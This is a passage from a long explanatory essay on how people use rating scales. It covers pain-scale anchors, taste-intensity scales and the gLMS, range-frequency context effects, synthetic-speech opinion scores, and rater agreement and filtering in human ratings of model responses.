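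Giving everyone the same painful stimulus removes differences in what caused the pain. Griffin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which healthy students rated the pain of cold water. At each temperature, scores of 4 and 7 were both within one standard deviation of the average. But the students may still have felt different amounts of pain. In *What does "moderate pain" mean?*, Becker, Fuchs and colleagues (2020) found that groups of people with different conceptions of rating scales also rated experimental pain differently. This suggests that some of the spread comes from how people use the scale. However, people can't be randomly assigned a conception of a scale, so the groups may also have differed in their sensitivity to pain.

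Some patients know that other people read the scale differently. *Painful subjects*, a study of people with Ehlers-Danlos syndromes (a group of inherited connective tissue disorders), quotes one participant as saying, "Me having a five is probably you having an 11." Most participants had changed how they used pain scales to fit what they thought clinicians expected. Their scores therefore depended on how they thought clinicians read the scale as well as on how they read it themselves.

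Other patients find an extreme easier to rate than an ordinary day. One woman interviewed for *I feel so stupid because I can't give a proper answer…*, a study of older adults with chronic pain, put her pain at "eight to ten". When the interviewer asked for a daily rating, she described how the pain came and went but never gave a number. Robinson-Papp, George and colleagues held focus groups with 36 outpatients with chronic pain. According to Griffin and colleagues' summary of the results, these patients were unsure what the anchors referred to and had trouble with the idea of "average pain".

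### The anchors patients find easiest

If patients find an extreme hard to imagine, a researcher might replace it with something they remember. *Preference for Different Anchor Descriptors on Visual Analogue Scales among Japanese Patients* (Yokobe, Kitahara and colleagues, 2014) tested this idea with 183 chronic-pain patients at a hospital clinic in Tokyo. Each patient rated their average pain over the past 24 hours on four lines printed on one sheet. The lines differed only in the top anchor. Patients then ranked the anchors by how easy they made it to answer.

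| Top anchor | Ranked first or second | Ranked first | Median score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst pain you have ever experienced | 69.8% | 38.5% | 66 |
| Worst pain bearable | 66.3% | 24.1% | 61 |
| Worst pain | 48.8% | 33.9% | 59 |
| Worst pain imaginable | 16.9% | 3.4% | 58 |

Patients clearly disliked the word "imaginable", and this did not differ significantly by age, sex, education or level of pain. Some said they remembered a pain they had felt instead of imagining one they hadn't. For those patients, the anchors "imaginable" and "experienced" may have meant the same thing.

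Yokobe and colleagues recommend "experienced" or "bearable" based on these rankings, but a scale that is easy to answer isn't necessarily valid, meaning that its scores reflect how much pain people are in. A patient whose worst experience was a sprained ankle and one who has passed a kidney stone can both answer the "experienced" version easily, but the top of the scale represents much less pain for the first patient. An anchor based on each person's own past could make the form more pleasant to fill in but comparisons between people less accurate. It might suit a doctor tracking one patient over time, as long as the patient doesn't experience pain worse than their previous worst in the meantime.

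The scores don't show which anchor is best. Patients who gave high scores on one line tended to give high scores on the other three (correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.87). These correlations may be too high, because patients could see their earlier marks on the same sheet and the lines were always in the same order. The study didn't use an outside measure of pain to compare the anchors.

### A randomised trial of two top anchors

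Tin and colleagues avoided both problems by giving each person only one wording and comparing the scores with other information about the person's health. They used an online registry of research volunteers to recruit American adults who were in pain at the time and had had pain for more than three months. Survey software randomly assigned 1,006 people to one of two versions of the Brief Pain Inventory, a common pain questionnaire. A score of 10 meant "pain as bad as you can imagine" in the version with the original wording and "extremely severe pain" in the other. Of those assigned, 424 completed the version with the original wording and 405 completed the other.

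Everyone rated their worst, least, average and current pain, and their pain on a typical day when it troubled them. Tin and colleagues expected people with vivid imaginations to give lower scores with the original wording, because they could picture worse pain than others could. They also expected this to weaken the relationship between the scores and other things that usually accompany pain.

The wording made no detectable difference to the average scores. The largest gap was for least pain, which averaged 3.07 with "extremely severe pain" and 2.85 with the original wording. If the wording had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 12% of the time (p = 0.12). The p-values for the other four questions were higher. Tin and colleagues also compared medians, score ranges and the share of people near the top of the scale, and found no clear difference.

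Their main analysis correlated the pain ratings with five measures that used neither top anchor. Three were ratings of fatigue, anxiety and depression. In the other two, people compared their pain with that of a typical day and with that of other people who had the same problem, choosing among five options from "much worse" to "much better". The table shows the results for the typical-day comparison next to the average scores.

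| Pain question | Average, "extremely severe" | Average, "can imagine" | Correlation, "extremely severe" | Correlation, "can imagine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 6.45 | 6.30 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Least | 3.07 | 2.85 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Average | 4.75 | 4.69 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Right now | 4.34 | 4.36 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

With "extremely severe pain", people whose pain was worse than usual were more likely to have high scores. Four pain questions and five measures give 20 correlations, and all 20 were higher with "extremely severe pain". The correlations aren't independent, because the same people gave all the answers. Tin and colleagues therefore used a permutation test, which shuffles people between the two groups many times to see how often chance produces a difference as large as the real one. The overall result was p = 0.005. When the measures were tested separately, the differences were significant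 only for the comparison with a typical day and the depression rating. Those for fatigue, anxiety and the comparison with other people could have been due to chance.

### Why equal averages can hide unequal validity

An invented example with four patients shows how a change of wording can leave the average unchanged and still make the scores less informative.

| Patient | Actual pain | Fatigue | Score with wording A | Score with wording B |
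|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6 |

With wording A, all four patients read the top anchor the same way. With wording B, patients 1 and 3 imagine a fairly mild worst pain and score too high, while patients 2 and 4 imagine a terrible one and score too low. Both wordings produce the scores 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the averages and histograms are identical, but with wording B every patient gets the wrong one of these scores. The correlation between score and actual pain falls from 1 to 0.6, and the correlation between score and fatigue falls from 0.99 to 0.71.

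Nobody can observe the column of actual pain, so in practice researchers need an outside measure, such as fatigue, to detect the problem. Neither test-retest consistency nor agreement among a patient's own answers can show that the patient interprets the endpoint in their own way. The two versions in the trial were about equally good by Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a set of questions agree. For four of the pain questions, alpha was 0.93 with "extremely severe pain" and 0.92 with the original wording.

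Because the two wordings give equal averages, a hospital that only wants the average pain on a ward could probably use either. Tin and colleagues see no reason to change the established cut-offs for severe pain. But equal averages don't show which wording is better for deciding which of two patients is in more pain.

The real data differ from the example in how spread out the scores are. The 20 correlations average 0.44 with "extremely severe pain" and 0.34 with the original wording. If the original wording had lowered them only by adding random errors to people's scores, it would also have raised the standard deviation by about 30%. For average pain, the standard deviation was slightly lower with the original wording, at 1.94 compared with 2.05. If the drop in the correlations is real, the original wording must also have reduced the differences between the scores of people in more pain and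 people in less. This could happen if people who could not picture the top anchor stayed near the middle of the scale, but the trial did not test that.

The stronger correlations may also have other explanations. Fatigue, anxiety and depression were rated from 0 to 10, as pain was, and someone who tends to choose high numbers may do so on every scale, which creates a correlation that has nothing to do with pain. If "extremely severe pain" led people to treat the pain scale more like the other scales, the correlations would rise without any gain in validity. A stronger correlation with depression might also mean that people were reporting distress as well as pain intensity. These objections apply less to the comparison with a typical day, because it used worded options and asked about pain itself, and it showed some of the largest gaps.

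### Imagination as the explanation

Tin and colleagues also tested whether imagination was responsible. They asked people whether they considered themselves creative and whether they regularly did creative work, and combined the answers into one score. If people with vivid imaginations picture a worse pain at the top of the scale, creative people should give lower pain scores than others when the anchor mentions imagining, but not when it says "extremely severe pain". None of the five pain questions showed this interaction between creativity and wording (all p-values were at least 0.2).

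The interaction was the only prediction that concerned imagination directly, so its absence weakens the proposed explanation but doesn't rule it out. About three-quarters of the participants called themselves creative, so the measure did little to separate them. It may also have measured the wrong thing, since a person can be creative without ever imagining severe pain. Differences in the endpoint could come from what people have been through, stories they have heard, or whether they take "imagine" literally. Any of these could weaken the correlations without affecting creative people more than others. Taste researchers face a related difficulty because people differ in the strongest taste they have known. They have tried to reduce it with labelled magnitude scales, whose words are spaced by the intensities people assign to them.

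"Extremely severe pain" might also work better for a reason unrelated to imagination, such as being a more ordinary phrase or being easier to place on the same range as "mild" and "moderate". The trial compared only two wordings, which differ in several ways, so it can't show which difference mattered. The evidence that the new wording gives more informative scores is stronger than the evidence for why.

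Tin and colleagues contacted 31,102 registered volunteers, and 1,133 of them, fewer than 4%, expressed interest. The median age of those who completed the survey was 53, and 78% were women. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differed much at the start, and similar shares of each completed the survey, so the low response rate alone does not explain the gap between them. But with so few people responding, the gap may not be as large among other people. The volunteers answered online, in English. A patient with a fresh fracture who answers a nurse aloud has less time to think about the anchor, and may have a reason to aim for a score that will bring pain relief. Because each volunteer answered only once, the trial also can't show which wording better detects whether a treatment has worked.

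Such trials are rare partly because they need many people. Tin and colleagues calculate that a trial needs about 1,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between correlations of 0.45 and 0.30. Most of the studies that Hjermstad and colleagues reviewed had far fewer, so they would probably have missed a difference of this size even if they had compared top anchors.

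## Why "very strong" is not the same strength for everyone

Pain researchers have long suspected that patients mean different things by the same words, but they have no independent measure of pain to check the words against. Taste researchers have a partial check, because some people are born with a keener sense of taste than others, and a good rating scale should show the difference. Linda Bartoshuk, a psychologist who studied these people at Yale, found that ordinary scales often failed to show it, and she attributed the failure to the scales' labels.

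### Words on an elastic ruler

"Strong coffee" and "strong pain" suggest very different intensities, as Bartoshuk (2000) notes in *Comparing Sensory Experiences Across Individuals*. *Modern Psychophysics and the Assessment of Human Oral Sensation* (Snyder, Prescott and Bartoshuk, 2006) explains that "strong" is an adjective that modifies a noun, so it has no absolute meaning until we know what is strong.

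"Strong" always means more than "weak", and the proportions between the words on a scale seem to be much the same for coffee as for pain. *Valid across-group comparisons with labeled scales* (Bartoshuk, Duffy and colleagues, 2004) compares the words to marks on an elastic ruler, which stretches or shrinks to fit whatever people are rating. A "very strong" smell of roses is weaker than a "very strong" headache because the ruler stretches further for headaches.

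In symbols, let M be the intensity at the top of a person's ruler for some domain, such as taste, and let p be the position of a word on the ruler, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The word then stands for an intensity of

I = M × p

If the relative spacing is constant, a given label's p is about the same for everyone. M differs between domains, and Bartoshuk argues that it also differs between people. Someone who feels a sensation of intensity I reports p = I / M, which is why the patient who pictured being burned alive gave a lower score than the one who pictured a broken leg. In the threshold model, a larger M moves all of a rater's thresholds further from zero by the same factor.

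### Supertasters and the sweetness of cola

In 1931 the chemist A. L. Fox was putting a compound called PTC into a bottle when some of it flew into the air. A colleague remarked on how bitter it was, but Fox tasted nothing. He and the geneticist Blakeslee then tested more than 2,500 people at a scientific meeting, and 28% of them found PTC tasteless. Later researchers switched to a related compound, PROP, which has no smell and is less toxic. Bartoshuk noticed that some people who could taste PROP found it moderately bitter, while others found it extremely bitter. She called the second group supertasters. They tend to have more fungiform papillae, the small structures on the tongue that hold taste buds, and they also report more burn from chilli and more creaminess from fat. The group has no natural boundary; Snyder and colleagues suggest defining supertasters as the quarter of people who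 give PROP the highest ratings.

If supertasters have always experienced more intense tastes, their words for taste intensity may cover a wider range. Snyder and colleagues describe a study that measured how intense a taste people meant by each word, using the loudness of tones as a common reference. The words from "very weak" to "very strong" kept roughly the same proportions among supertasters and nontasters, but the range was wider among supertasters.

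*Measuring Magnitude*, an Association for Psychological Science report of a lecture by Bartoshuk, describes her demonstration with cola. Supertasters and normal tasters rated the cola's sweetness on an ordinary scale from zero to the maximum, and both groups chose a point slightly above the middle. She then asked them to adjust a tone until it was as loud as the cola was sweet. Normal tasters stopped at 80 decibels and supertasters at 90. An increase of 10 decibels roughly doubles how loud a tone seems, so the supertasters appeared to find the cola about twice as sweet. A lecture report is thin evidence for the exact size of the difference, but the example shows clearly how two groups can give the same rating to sensations of different strength.

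### How a difference can shrink, vanish or reverse

This invented example shows how the elastic ruler affects comparisons between groups. Suppose the taste ruler reaches 100 for people in group P but only 50 for people in group N. Everyone rates three drinks from 0 to 10 and spaces the points evenly along their own ruler.

| Drink | Intensity felt by N | Intensity felt by P | N's score | P's score |
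|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 80 | 4 | 8 |
| B | 40 | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 40 | 60 | 8 | 6 |

Drink A tastes four times as intense to P as to N, but P's score is only twice as high. Drink B tastes twice as intense to P, and the scores are equal. Drink C tastes one and a half times as intense to P, yet P gives it the lower score. Each point on P's scale stands for twice as much intensity as a point on N's, so the scores reverse the true order whenever a drink tastes more intense to P than to N but less than twice as intense.

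A reversal of this kind seems to have occurred in a 1991 experiment that Bartoshuk criticises. All participants tasted the same quinine solution, and the researchers told them to place its bitterness at the top of a 150 mm line. Tasters and nontasters of PROP then gave quinine the same average ratings, and nontasters seemed to find potassium chloride more bitter than tasters did. According to Bartoshuk, both substances taste more bitter to tasters, but the gap is larger for quinine. By fixing quinine at the top for everyone, the researchers made each millimetre of the line stand for more bitterness for tasters than for nontasters, and they underestimated this difference. Giving everyone the same example of the top anchor made the comparison worse, because the example was not equally bitter to everyone.

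Scales can also hide differences by ending too low. Bartoshuk had 97 people rate the bitterness of a paper soaked in PROP on two scales, a nine-point scale that ended at "very strong" and a longer one that continued past it. On the longer scale, more than half of the people gave ratings above "very strong". On the nine-point scale, supertasters and some medium tasters clustered together at the top. In a separate test, ratings of sugar's sweetness correlated with PROP tasting on the longer scale (0.32) but not detectably on a nine-point scale (0.09).

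Some researchers have replied that a taste difference large enough to affect diet or health should show up on any scale. Snyder and colleagues answer that an effect can exist even if a particular scale fails to detect it. Bartoshuk reviewed 16 sets of results on sugar and PROP. Eleven showed a relationship, and for each of the other five she found a flaw in the method that could explain why it did not. Such flaws are easier to find afterwards than to predict, so the direct comparison of two scales on the same people is better evidence for her case.

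### Comparing taste with sound

The cola test is an example of magnitude matching, in which researchers compare people by having them express one sensation relative to another. Magnitude matching grew out of magnitude estimation, which the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens developed. In magnitude estimation, people rate sensations with any numbers they like, as long as a sensation that seems twice as intense gets a number twice as large. If one person rates two sugar solutions 4 and 8 and another rates them 50 and 100, both find the second solution twice as sweet. The second person doesn't necessarily taste more sweetness, because the size of the numbers is arbitrary.

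In magnitude matching, people also rate a standard, such as a tone, on the same scale. Researchers then rescale each person's numbers so that the standard has the same value for everyone. Suppose that after rescaling, the tone's average rating is 10 in both groups, while PTC's is 40 for tasters and 20 for nontasters. If the tone is equally loud to both groups on average, PTC is twice as bitter to tasters as to nontasters.

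The result depends on that condition. In 1975 Bartoshuk and her student Hall used salt water as the standard because they assumed that the ability to taste PTC was unrelated to how salty salt tastes. Tasters found PTC much more bitter than nontasters did. Later work showed that salt also tastes stronger to supertasters, so the early comparisons had understated the difference. If PTC is twice as bitter to one group but salt is also 1.5 times as salty to them, dividing by saltiness gives a ratio of only 1.33.

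Sound is a safer choice because hearing and taste are probably unrelated. Magnitude matching requires only that good and poor hearing be spread evenly over the groups, not that everyone hear equally well. It can therefore compare large groups, where differences in hearing average out, but it can't reliably compare two individuals. If one person matches a cola to a louder tone than another person does, the first may taste more sweetness or may hear less well.

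Even with tones, the order of the stimuli can distort the result. In a 1988 study, researchers mixed tones, salt and PROP in random order, and salt seemed equally intense to everyone. Bartoshuk now thinks the intense bitterness of PROP made the tones seem louder to tasters, which hid their stronger sense of salt. When she and her colleagues presented PROP last, supertasters rated salt as more intense than others did.

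### Building the labelled magnitude scale

Matching sounds to tastes takes equipment and time, so researchers wanted a printed scale that would do the same job. They started with the labelled magnitude scale. For *Derivation and evaluation of a semantic scale of oral sensation magnitude* (Green, Shaffer and Gilmore, 1993), people used magnitude estimation to rate words such as "weak" and "strong" alongside imagined sensations in the mouth, such as the sweetness of a banana or biting one's tongue. Green and colleagues then placed each word on a line at its average intensity. When other participants used the scale to rate sweetness, cold and chemical irritation, the results were not statistically different from those of magnitude estimation, but they changed when the words were spaced evenly.

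Bartoshuk and colleagues later turned the scale into the general labelled magnitude scale (gLMS) by changing its top anchor to "strongest imaginable sensation of any kind". *Profiling Individual Differences in Alcoholic Beverage Preference and Consumption* (Cravero, Laureati and colleagues, 2020) gives the positions of the words on the gLMS, though other studies round these positions slightly differently.

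| Anchor | Position on the gLMS | Position if evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|
| No sensation | 0 | 0 |
| Barely detectable | 1.4 | 16.7 |
| Weak | 6 | 33.3 |
| Moderate | 17 | 50 |
| Strong | 34.7 | 66.7 |
| Very strong | 52.5 | 83.3 |
| Strongest imaginable sensation of any kind | 100 | 100 |

Participants see only the words, and researchers read off the numbers afterwards. "Strong" is about twice as high as "moderate", and the top anchor is about twice as high as "very strong". Many surveys would code these words as 0 to 6, which makes the step from "weak" to "moderate" equal to the step from "very strong" to the top, although the second step is more than four times as long on the gLMS.

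The new top anchor, the strongest imaginable sensation of any kind, is meant to represent the same intensity for everyone. "Strongest imaginable oral sensation" wouldn't do this, because supertasters also feel pain and touch in the mouth more intensely. The strongest sensation of any kind might be a pain or a noise, which nontasters should be able to imagine as well as supertasters can. Suppose that this sensation has an intensity of 200 for both P and N in the earlier example. Drink B, which both groups scored 8 out of 10, now gets 20 out of 100 from N and 40 from P, so the scores again show the twofold difference.

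The new anchor works only if people consider sensations other than the taste of the drink. Cravero and colleagues therefore trained their 2,388 Italian participants before any tasting, asking them to think about the cold of an ice cube in the mouth, the noise of a low-flying plane and the pain of shutting a finger in a door. For practice, participants rated the brightest light they had ever seen.

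Bartoshuk and colleagues had 100 people rate tastes and tones with both the gLMS and magnitude matching, and the two methods gave similar results. Bartoshuk had argued earlier that such agreement supports both methods, because magnitude matching assumes that hearing is unrelated to taste, while the gLMS assumes that the strongest imaginable sensation is unrelated to taste. But the methods would also agree if supertasters felt everything more intensely, including sounds and the worst pain they could imagine. Both methods would then understate how intensely supertasters experience tastes.

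### From intensity to liking

Rating a response's quality is more like rating how much you like a food than rating how bitter it is. Food companies usually measure liking on a nine-point scale that ends at "like extremely". This scale has the same weakness, since people who get intense pleasure from food may mean more by "extremely" than others do. A hedonic version of the gLMS runs from the strongest imaginable disliking of any kind to the strongest imaginable liking of any kind.

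Kalva, Sims and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of the Hedonic General Labeled Magnitude Scale*, tested the nine-point scale and the gLMS, each with 200 panellists. They rated foods they tasted and foods they remembered, including their favourite and least favourite. The two scales were about equally good at showing which foods a person preferred, but Kalva and colleagues favoured the gLMS for comparing groups. On the nine-point scale, people's use of the extreme labels was closely tied to their most extreme feelings about food, while the endpoints of the gLMS referred to experiences unrelated to food. Supertasters also showed more extreme liking for their favourite foods and more extreme disliking for their least favourite.

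An elastic ruler would produce this equal performance within each person, because stretching it doesn't change the order of one person's ratings. The gLMS allows valid comparisons between people only if their best and worst experiences are unrelated to food. If someone's greatest pleasure in life is a meal, food still sets the top of their scale.

### Doubts about the repaired scale

The word "imaginable" may cause trouble here, as it may in pain scales, and Snyder and colleagues consider it a poor standard. They suggest a line labelled only at its ends, from "no sensation" to the "strongest sensation of any kind ever experienced". Raters would then differ in what they have experienced rather than in what they can imagine, and those differences may or may not be smaller.

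Removing the words in the middle would solve another problem, which is that many people who use the gLMS mark the line only at the words. For them the line becomes a set of categories, and someone who feels a bitterness a little above "strong" has to choose between about 35 and about 52. The careful spacing of the words then makes their scores less precise, because the largest gaps are at the top.

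A more basic doubt is whether someone who gives 40 feels twice as much as someone who gives 20. Sensations with intensities 1 and 2 have a larger ratio than sensations with intensities 8 and 10, but a smaller difference. People who can judge both ratios and differences should therefore order the two pairs differently in the two tasks. Birnbaum (1980) analysed nine experiments and found strong support for the theory that people do the same thing in both tasks, probably comparing sensations by subtraction. If so, the numbers in magnitude estimation don't measure ratios of sensation. Green and colleagues showed that their scale gives the same results as magnitude estimation, so it wouldn't measure those ratios either. This casts doubt on the claim that cola is twice as sweet to supertasters, but not on the claim that it is sweeter to them.

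Ratings on the gLMS also partly reflect personal scale use. In *The Relationships Between Common Measurements of Taste Function* (Webb, Bolhuis and colleagues, 2015), 65 women used it to rate the bitterness of PROP and the heaviness of six identical-looking jars filled with different amounts of sand. Women who rated PROP as more bitter also tended to rate the jars as heavier, with a correlation of 0.46. Taste sensitivity should not affect how heavy a jar feels, so Webb and colleagues concluded that some women marked higher on the line whatever they were rating, and used the heaviness ratings to correct for this. After the correction, women who found one taste intense still tended to find the others intense, so scale use did not explain all of the variation.

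Without such a correction, a wide range of scores reflects both differences in how people taste and differences in how they use the scale. *One of the major challenges of masking the bitter taste in medications*, a review of ways to measure bitterness, cites a study in which people rated the same quinine solution anywhere from 8.7 to 90 on the gLMS.

Researchers also dispute the anatomical evidence. Snyder and colleagues report that the number of papillae on a person's tongue is clearly related to taste intensity on the gLMS and in magnitude matching, but much less so on category scales. If so, counting papillae is a valuable check, because the count doesn't depend on how anyone reads a label. But Webb and colleagues found no relationship between papillae and taste ratings. They acknowledge that they did not ask about damage to the taste nerves, which can weaken taste without changing the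 number of papillae.

Bartoshuk concedes that researchers will probably never find a standard that everyone perceives identically. The Association for Psychological Science's *On Self Reports*, a reply to a newspaper article about her views, cites this concession against her. It calls her reported opposition to adjective scales extreme, and argues that every method has flaws and that psychologists should ask when and how to use such scales. Kalva and colleagues' results fit a middle position, in which ordinary words work well for comparing foods but poorly for comparing groups of people.

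Groups with different experiences do not always use a scale differently, even when there is reason to expect it. *Measuring Magnitude* suggests that women who have given birth have a wider range of pain to fit onto the scale, so a 4 from them means more pain than a 4 from a man. *Communication of pain intensity and unpleasantness through magnitude ratings* (2023) tested scale use with sounds, lights and painful stimuli. People gave higher ratings on numerical scales than on visual analogue scales, but differences in scale use did not seem to contribute much to gender differences in pain. Researchers therefore need to measure whether two groups use a scale differently, even when there is a plausible argument that they do.

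### One rater, two batches

A ruler can also stretch for the same person from one day to the next, depending on what else there is to rate. Allen Parducci, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed range-frequency theory to predict this effect. According to Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, the judgement J of an item is a compromise between two quantities:

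J = w × R + (1 − w) × F

R is the item's position in the range, as a proportion of the distance from the lowest item to the highest. F is its rank, as the proportion of items below it. The weight w is between 0 and 1, and J is then converted to the points of the scale.

A response with a latent quality of 60 has a range value of (60 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 0.67, in a batch that runs from 20 to 80. In a better batch that runs from 50 to 95, its range value is (60 − 50) / (95 − 50), or 0.22. If range alone mattered, a rater using a five-point scale would give the same response about 3.7 in the first batch and 1.9 in the second, even though their opinion of it had not changed.

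Rank can have a similar effect when the range stays the same. Suppose both batches run from 20 to 80, but 90% of the responses in the first are worse than ours, compared with 20% in the second. With w at 0.5, J is 0.78 in the first batch and 0.43 in the second, or about 4.1 and 2.7 on the five-point scale. A rater who receives mostly good responses will therefore look severe to anyone who compares the scores without checking what was in each batch.

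Parducci tested the theory with lifted weights, the sizes of squares, sweetened lemonade and small sums of money. In the money experiment, people turned over cards and rated their satisfaction with each payment from 1 to 7. Two groups won the same amount, an average of 14 cents per payment. The first group's payments ranged from 1 to 21 cents and were mostly near the top of that range, while the second group's ranged from 7 to 27 cents and were mostly near the bottom. With w at 0.5, the theory predicts average ratings of 4.5 for the first group and 3.5 for the second. The actual averages were 4.5 and 3.4. Parducci also calculates that replacing half of the first group's 21-cent payments with 30-cent ones would lower its average rating to 4.0, because every other payment would look worse beside the new maximum.

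Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) extended this work to a social judgement by having people evaluate hypothetical students from their exam scores. The details of the theory are still unsettled. *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* describes evidence that rank affects many kinds of judgement, but also a rival theory. In that theory, people imagine a bell curve based on the average and extreme salaries, and judge each salary by its rank on that curve. Both theories predict that the same item will get different ratings depending on the other items presented with it.

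### Synthetic voices rated in better company

Researchers who build synthetic voices commonly have listeners rate recordings from 1 to 5 and average the ratings into a mean opinion score. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) tested how much a voice's score depends on the other voices rated with it. Range-equalizing bias is the tendency of listeners to use the whole scale however good or bad the recordings are.

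Researchers started with an existing listening test of 187 speech systems, including some natural speech. They repeatedly kept roughly the best half, which gave them sets of 93, 46, 23 and 11 systems. Two hundred native English speakers each rated recordings from one set, using a five-point scale with every point labeled, from "very bad" to "very good". In the original test, nobody had given a 1 to any of the top 11 systems. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s, and the lowest-ranked system scored 1.28 points less than before. The labels had not changed, but listeners now seemed to apply "very bad" to voices that had earlier sounded fairly good.

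The smaller test also showed more differences between the voices. Of the 55 pairs that the 11 systems form, only two differed significantly in the original test, compared with 25 in the smaller one. Cooper and Yamagishi had recruited new listeners, who may have been stricter. That could explain a general drop in scores, but it would not easily explain why so many more pairs differed or why some of the best systems scored slightly higher than before.

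The listeners only partly stretched their scores to fill the scale. They still chose high scores more often than low ones, even though they had never heard the poor systems, so they kept some absolute sense of quality. Range-frequency theory in its simplest form does not account for this, because it treats the current batch as the only context. People also judge by a standard formed over a lifetime of hearing voices, which the batch shifts but does not replace.

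Cooper and Yamagishi recommend that researchers who want to tell similar systems apart test them within a narrow range of quality, but warn that the weakest systems will then get low scores even if they are good. A narrow range therefore helps to rank the voices but makes it harder to say how good any of them is. Differences in the range of voices tested also complicate comparisons over time. Published scores for one system, Tacotron 2, fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The tests differed in many ways, but Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that the scores fell partly because listeners heard Tacotron 2 alongside better voices.

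Playing the same reference recordings in every test can steady a scale, but listeners also compare each recording with the others they have just heard. Cooper and Yamagishi describe earlier experiments in which listeners heard several systems together with a high-quality reference and one or more deliberately poor samples. Even when the poor samples stayed the same, scores changed with the proportion of good and bad voices among the rest. Developers hope a calibration set will steady text raters' scores in the same way, but these raters also compare each item with the others they have just read.

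## How consistently people score a single piece of text

In the 1990s, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded evaluations of machine translation in which people scored how much of the original meaning each translation kept. On the five-point scale that became standard, 5 meant all of the meaning, 4 most, 3 much, 2 little and 1 none. Labeling every point should make one person's 3 mean the same as another's, but it is hard to say where "much" ends and "most" begins, and raters have to choose one or the other for a translation that falls between them.

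In the 2010s the Conference on Machine Translation, which compares systems every year, adopted a slider that recorded a number from 0 to 100 and had labels only at its ends. This removed the vague words in the middle, let raters record small differences, and made it easier for the organisers to adjust for raters who scored high or low throughout. But each rater now had to decide alone what a 60 meant.

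### Buttons, sliders and blank lines

*Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the rating format makes a difference. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, judged how the writers of 100 Amazon product reviews felt about the products. They answered with seven labelled buttons (from "strongly negative" to "strongly positive"), a slider, or a visual analogue line. A slider's handle may pull answers towards its starting position, whereas the line starts out blank. Each format also had a two-question version, with one scale for negative feelings and another for positive ones. Ten workers rated each review in each version.

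The table gives the intraclass correlation for one rating and for the average of ten. The last column compares the averages with the number of stars the reviewers gave.

| Format | One rating | Average of ten | Correlation with stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.881 |
| Slider | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.881 |
| Blank line | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.877 |
| Buttons, two questions | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.828 |
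| Slider, two questions | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.872 |
| Blank line, two questions | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.879 |

Single ratings made on the blank line were clearly less reliable than those made with the buttons or the slider. Averaging ten ratings nearly removed this gap, which is why the correlations with the stars are so similar. The format matters more when a project collects only one or two ratings per item. The stars aren't a perfect standard, because some reviewers give five stars more freely than others.

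Han and colleagues therefore built a second standard from comparisons. Workers saw four reviews at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. Repeated rounds sorted the reviews into 27 ordered groups. With one randomly drawn rating per review, ratings from the sliders matched this order noticeably better than those from the buttons or the blank line. The one-question slider was also the fastest format. The researchers recommend it, although they cite earlier survey research that found little difference between such formats in reliability or speed.

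Consistency depended far more on what people were judging than on the format. Han and colleagues used the same slider to collect ratings of replies in short conversations, some written by people and most by chatbots of the time. Two workers' ratings of the same reply had a correlation of only about 0.3. The intraclass correlation of about 0.7 is a different statistic, but the gap is too large to come from that difference. Most readers can tell whether a reviewer liked a toaster, but whether a reply suits a conversation depends more on taste, and judging response quality is closer to judging replies.

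### What filtering does to agreement

Raters of model responses in HelpSteer2 seem to have agreed much more closely. Their weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 and then to 0.791, but partly because Wang and colleagues discarded some ratings.

The first rise reflects both clearer guidelines, which may have brought the raters' readings of the scale closer together, and the removal of outlying ratings and of raters who often disagreed with others. At first, three people scored each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people scored it, and only the three closest scores counted.

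Selecting ratings this way can produce apparent agreement where there is none. If every rater picked a score from 0 to 4 at random, with each score equally likely, weighted kappa would be 0. After the rule of adding two raters and keeping the closest three, it would rise to about 0.67. The raters in HelpSteer2 were not guessing, so fewer responses needed extra ratings. The average of 3.41 raters per response implies about 20%, compared with 48% for random scores. Some of the rise to 0.706 is therefore probably real, but the published values don't show how much.

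The same rule can hide differences in how raters use the scale. Suppose the first three scores for a response are 4, 4 and 1, and the two extra raters give it a 3 and a 1. The closest three scores are 3, 4 and 4, so both 1s are dropped and the average rises from 2.6 to 3.7. If the two low scores came from people who read the anchors strictly, the dataset keeps no record of that reading. A rater who is consistently two points stricter than others will also disagree with them often, and so may lose all of their ratings, however carefully they read.

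In the final step, Wang and colleagues removed about 10% of the samples for wide gaps in helpfulness scores. They changed nothing else, so this step shows the effect of selection more clearly. Agreement improved almost only on attributes closely related to helpfulness. Kappa for correctness, which has a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness in this dataset, rose from 0.715 to 0.793. Kappa for complexity, which has little to do with helpfulness, rose only from 0.416 to 0.427.

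Wang and colleagues had good reason to filter, since noisy ratings can make a reward model less accurate. They acknowledge that some disagreement reflects real differences in preference. But excluding raters does not always help. When Han and colleagues left out the 5% or 20% of workers who agreed least with others, the models they trained to score conversation replies were not significantly better.

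### Trained raters with a rubric

Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, gave their raters much more help than a label on each point of the scale. They wrote 90 instructions about Korean culture and society and collected answers from 31 language models. Fifteen native Korean speakers scored the answers from 1 to 5, with two people scoring each answer. Each rater had half an hour of training, a scoring rubric and a reference answer that deserved a 5, and they had to justify every score.

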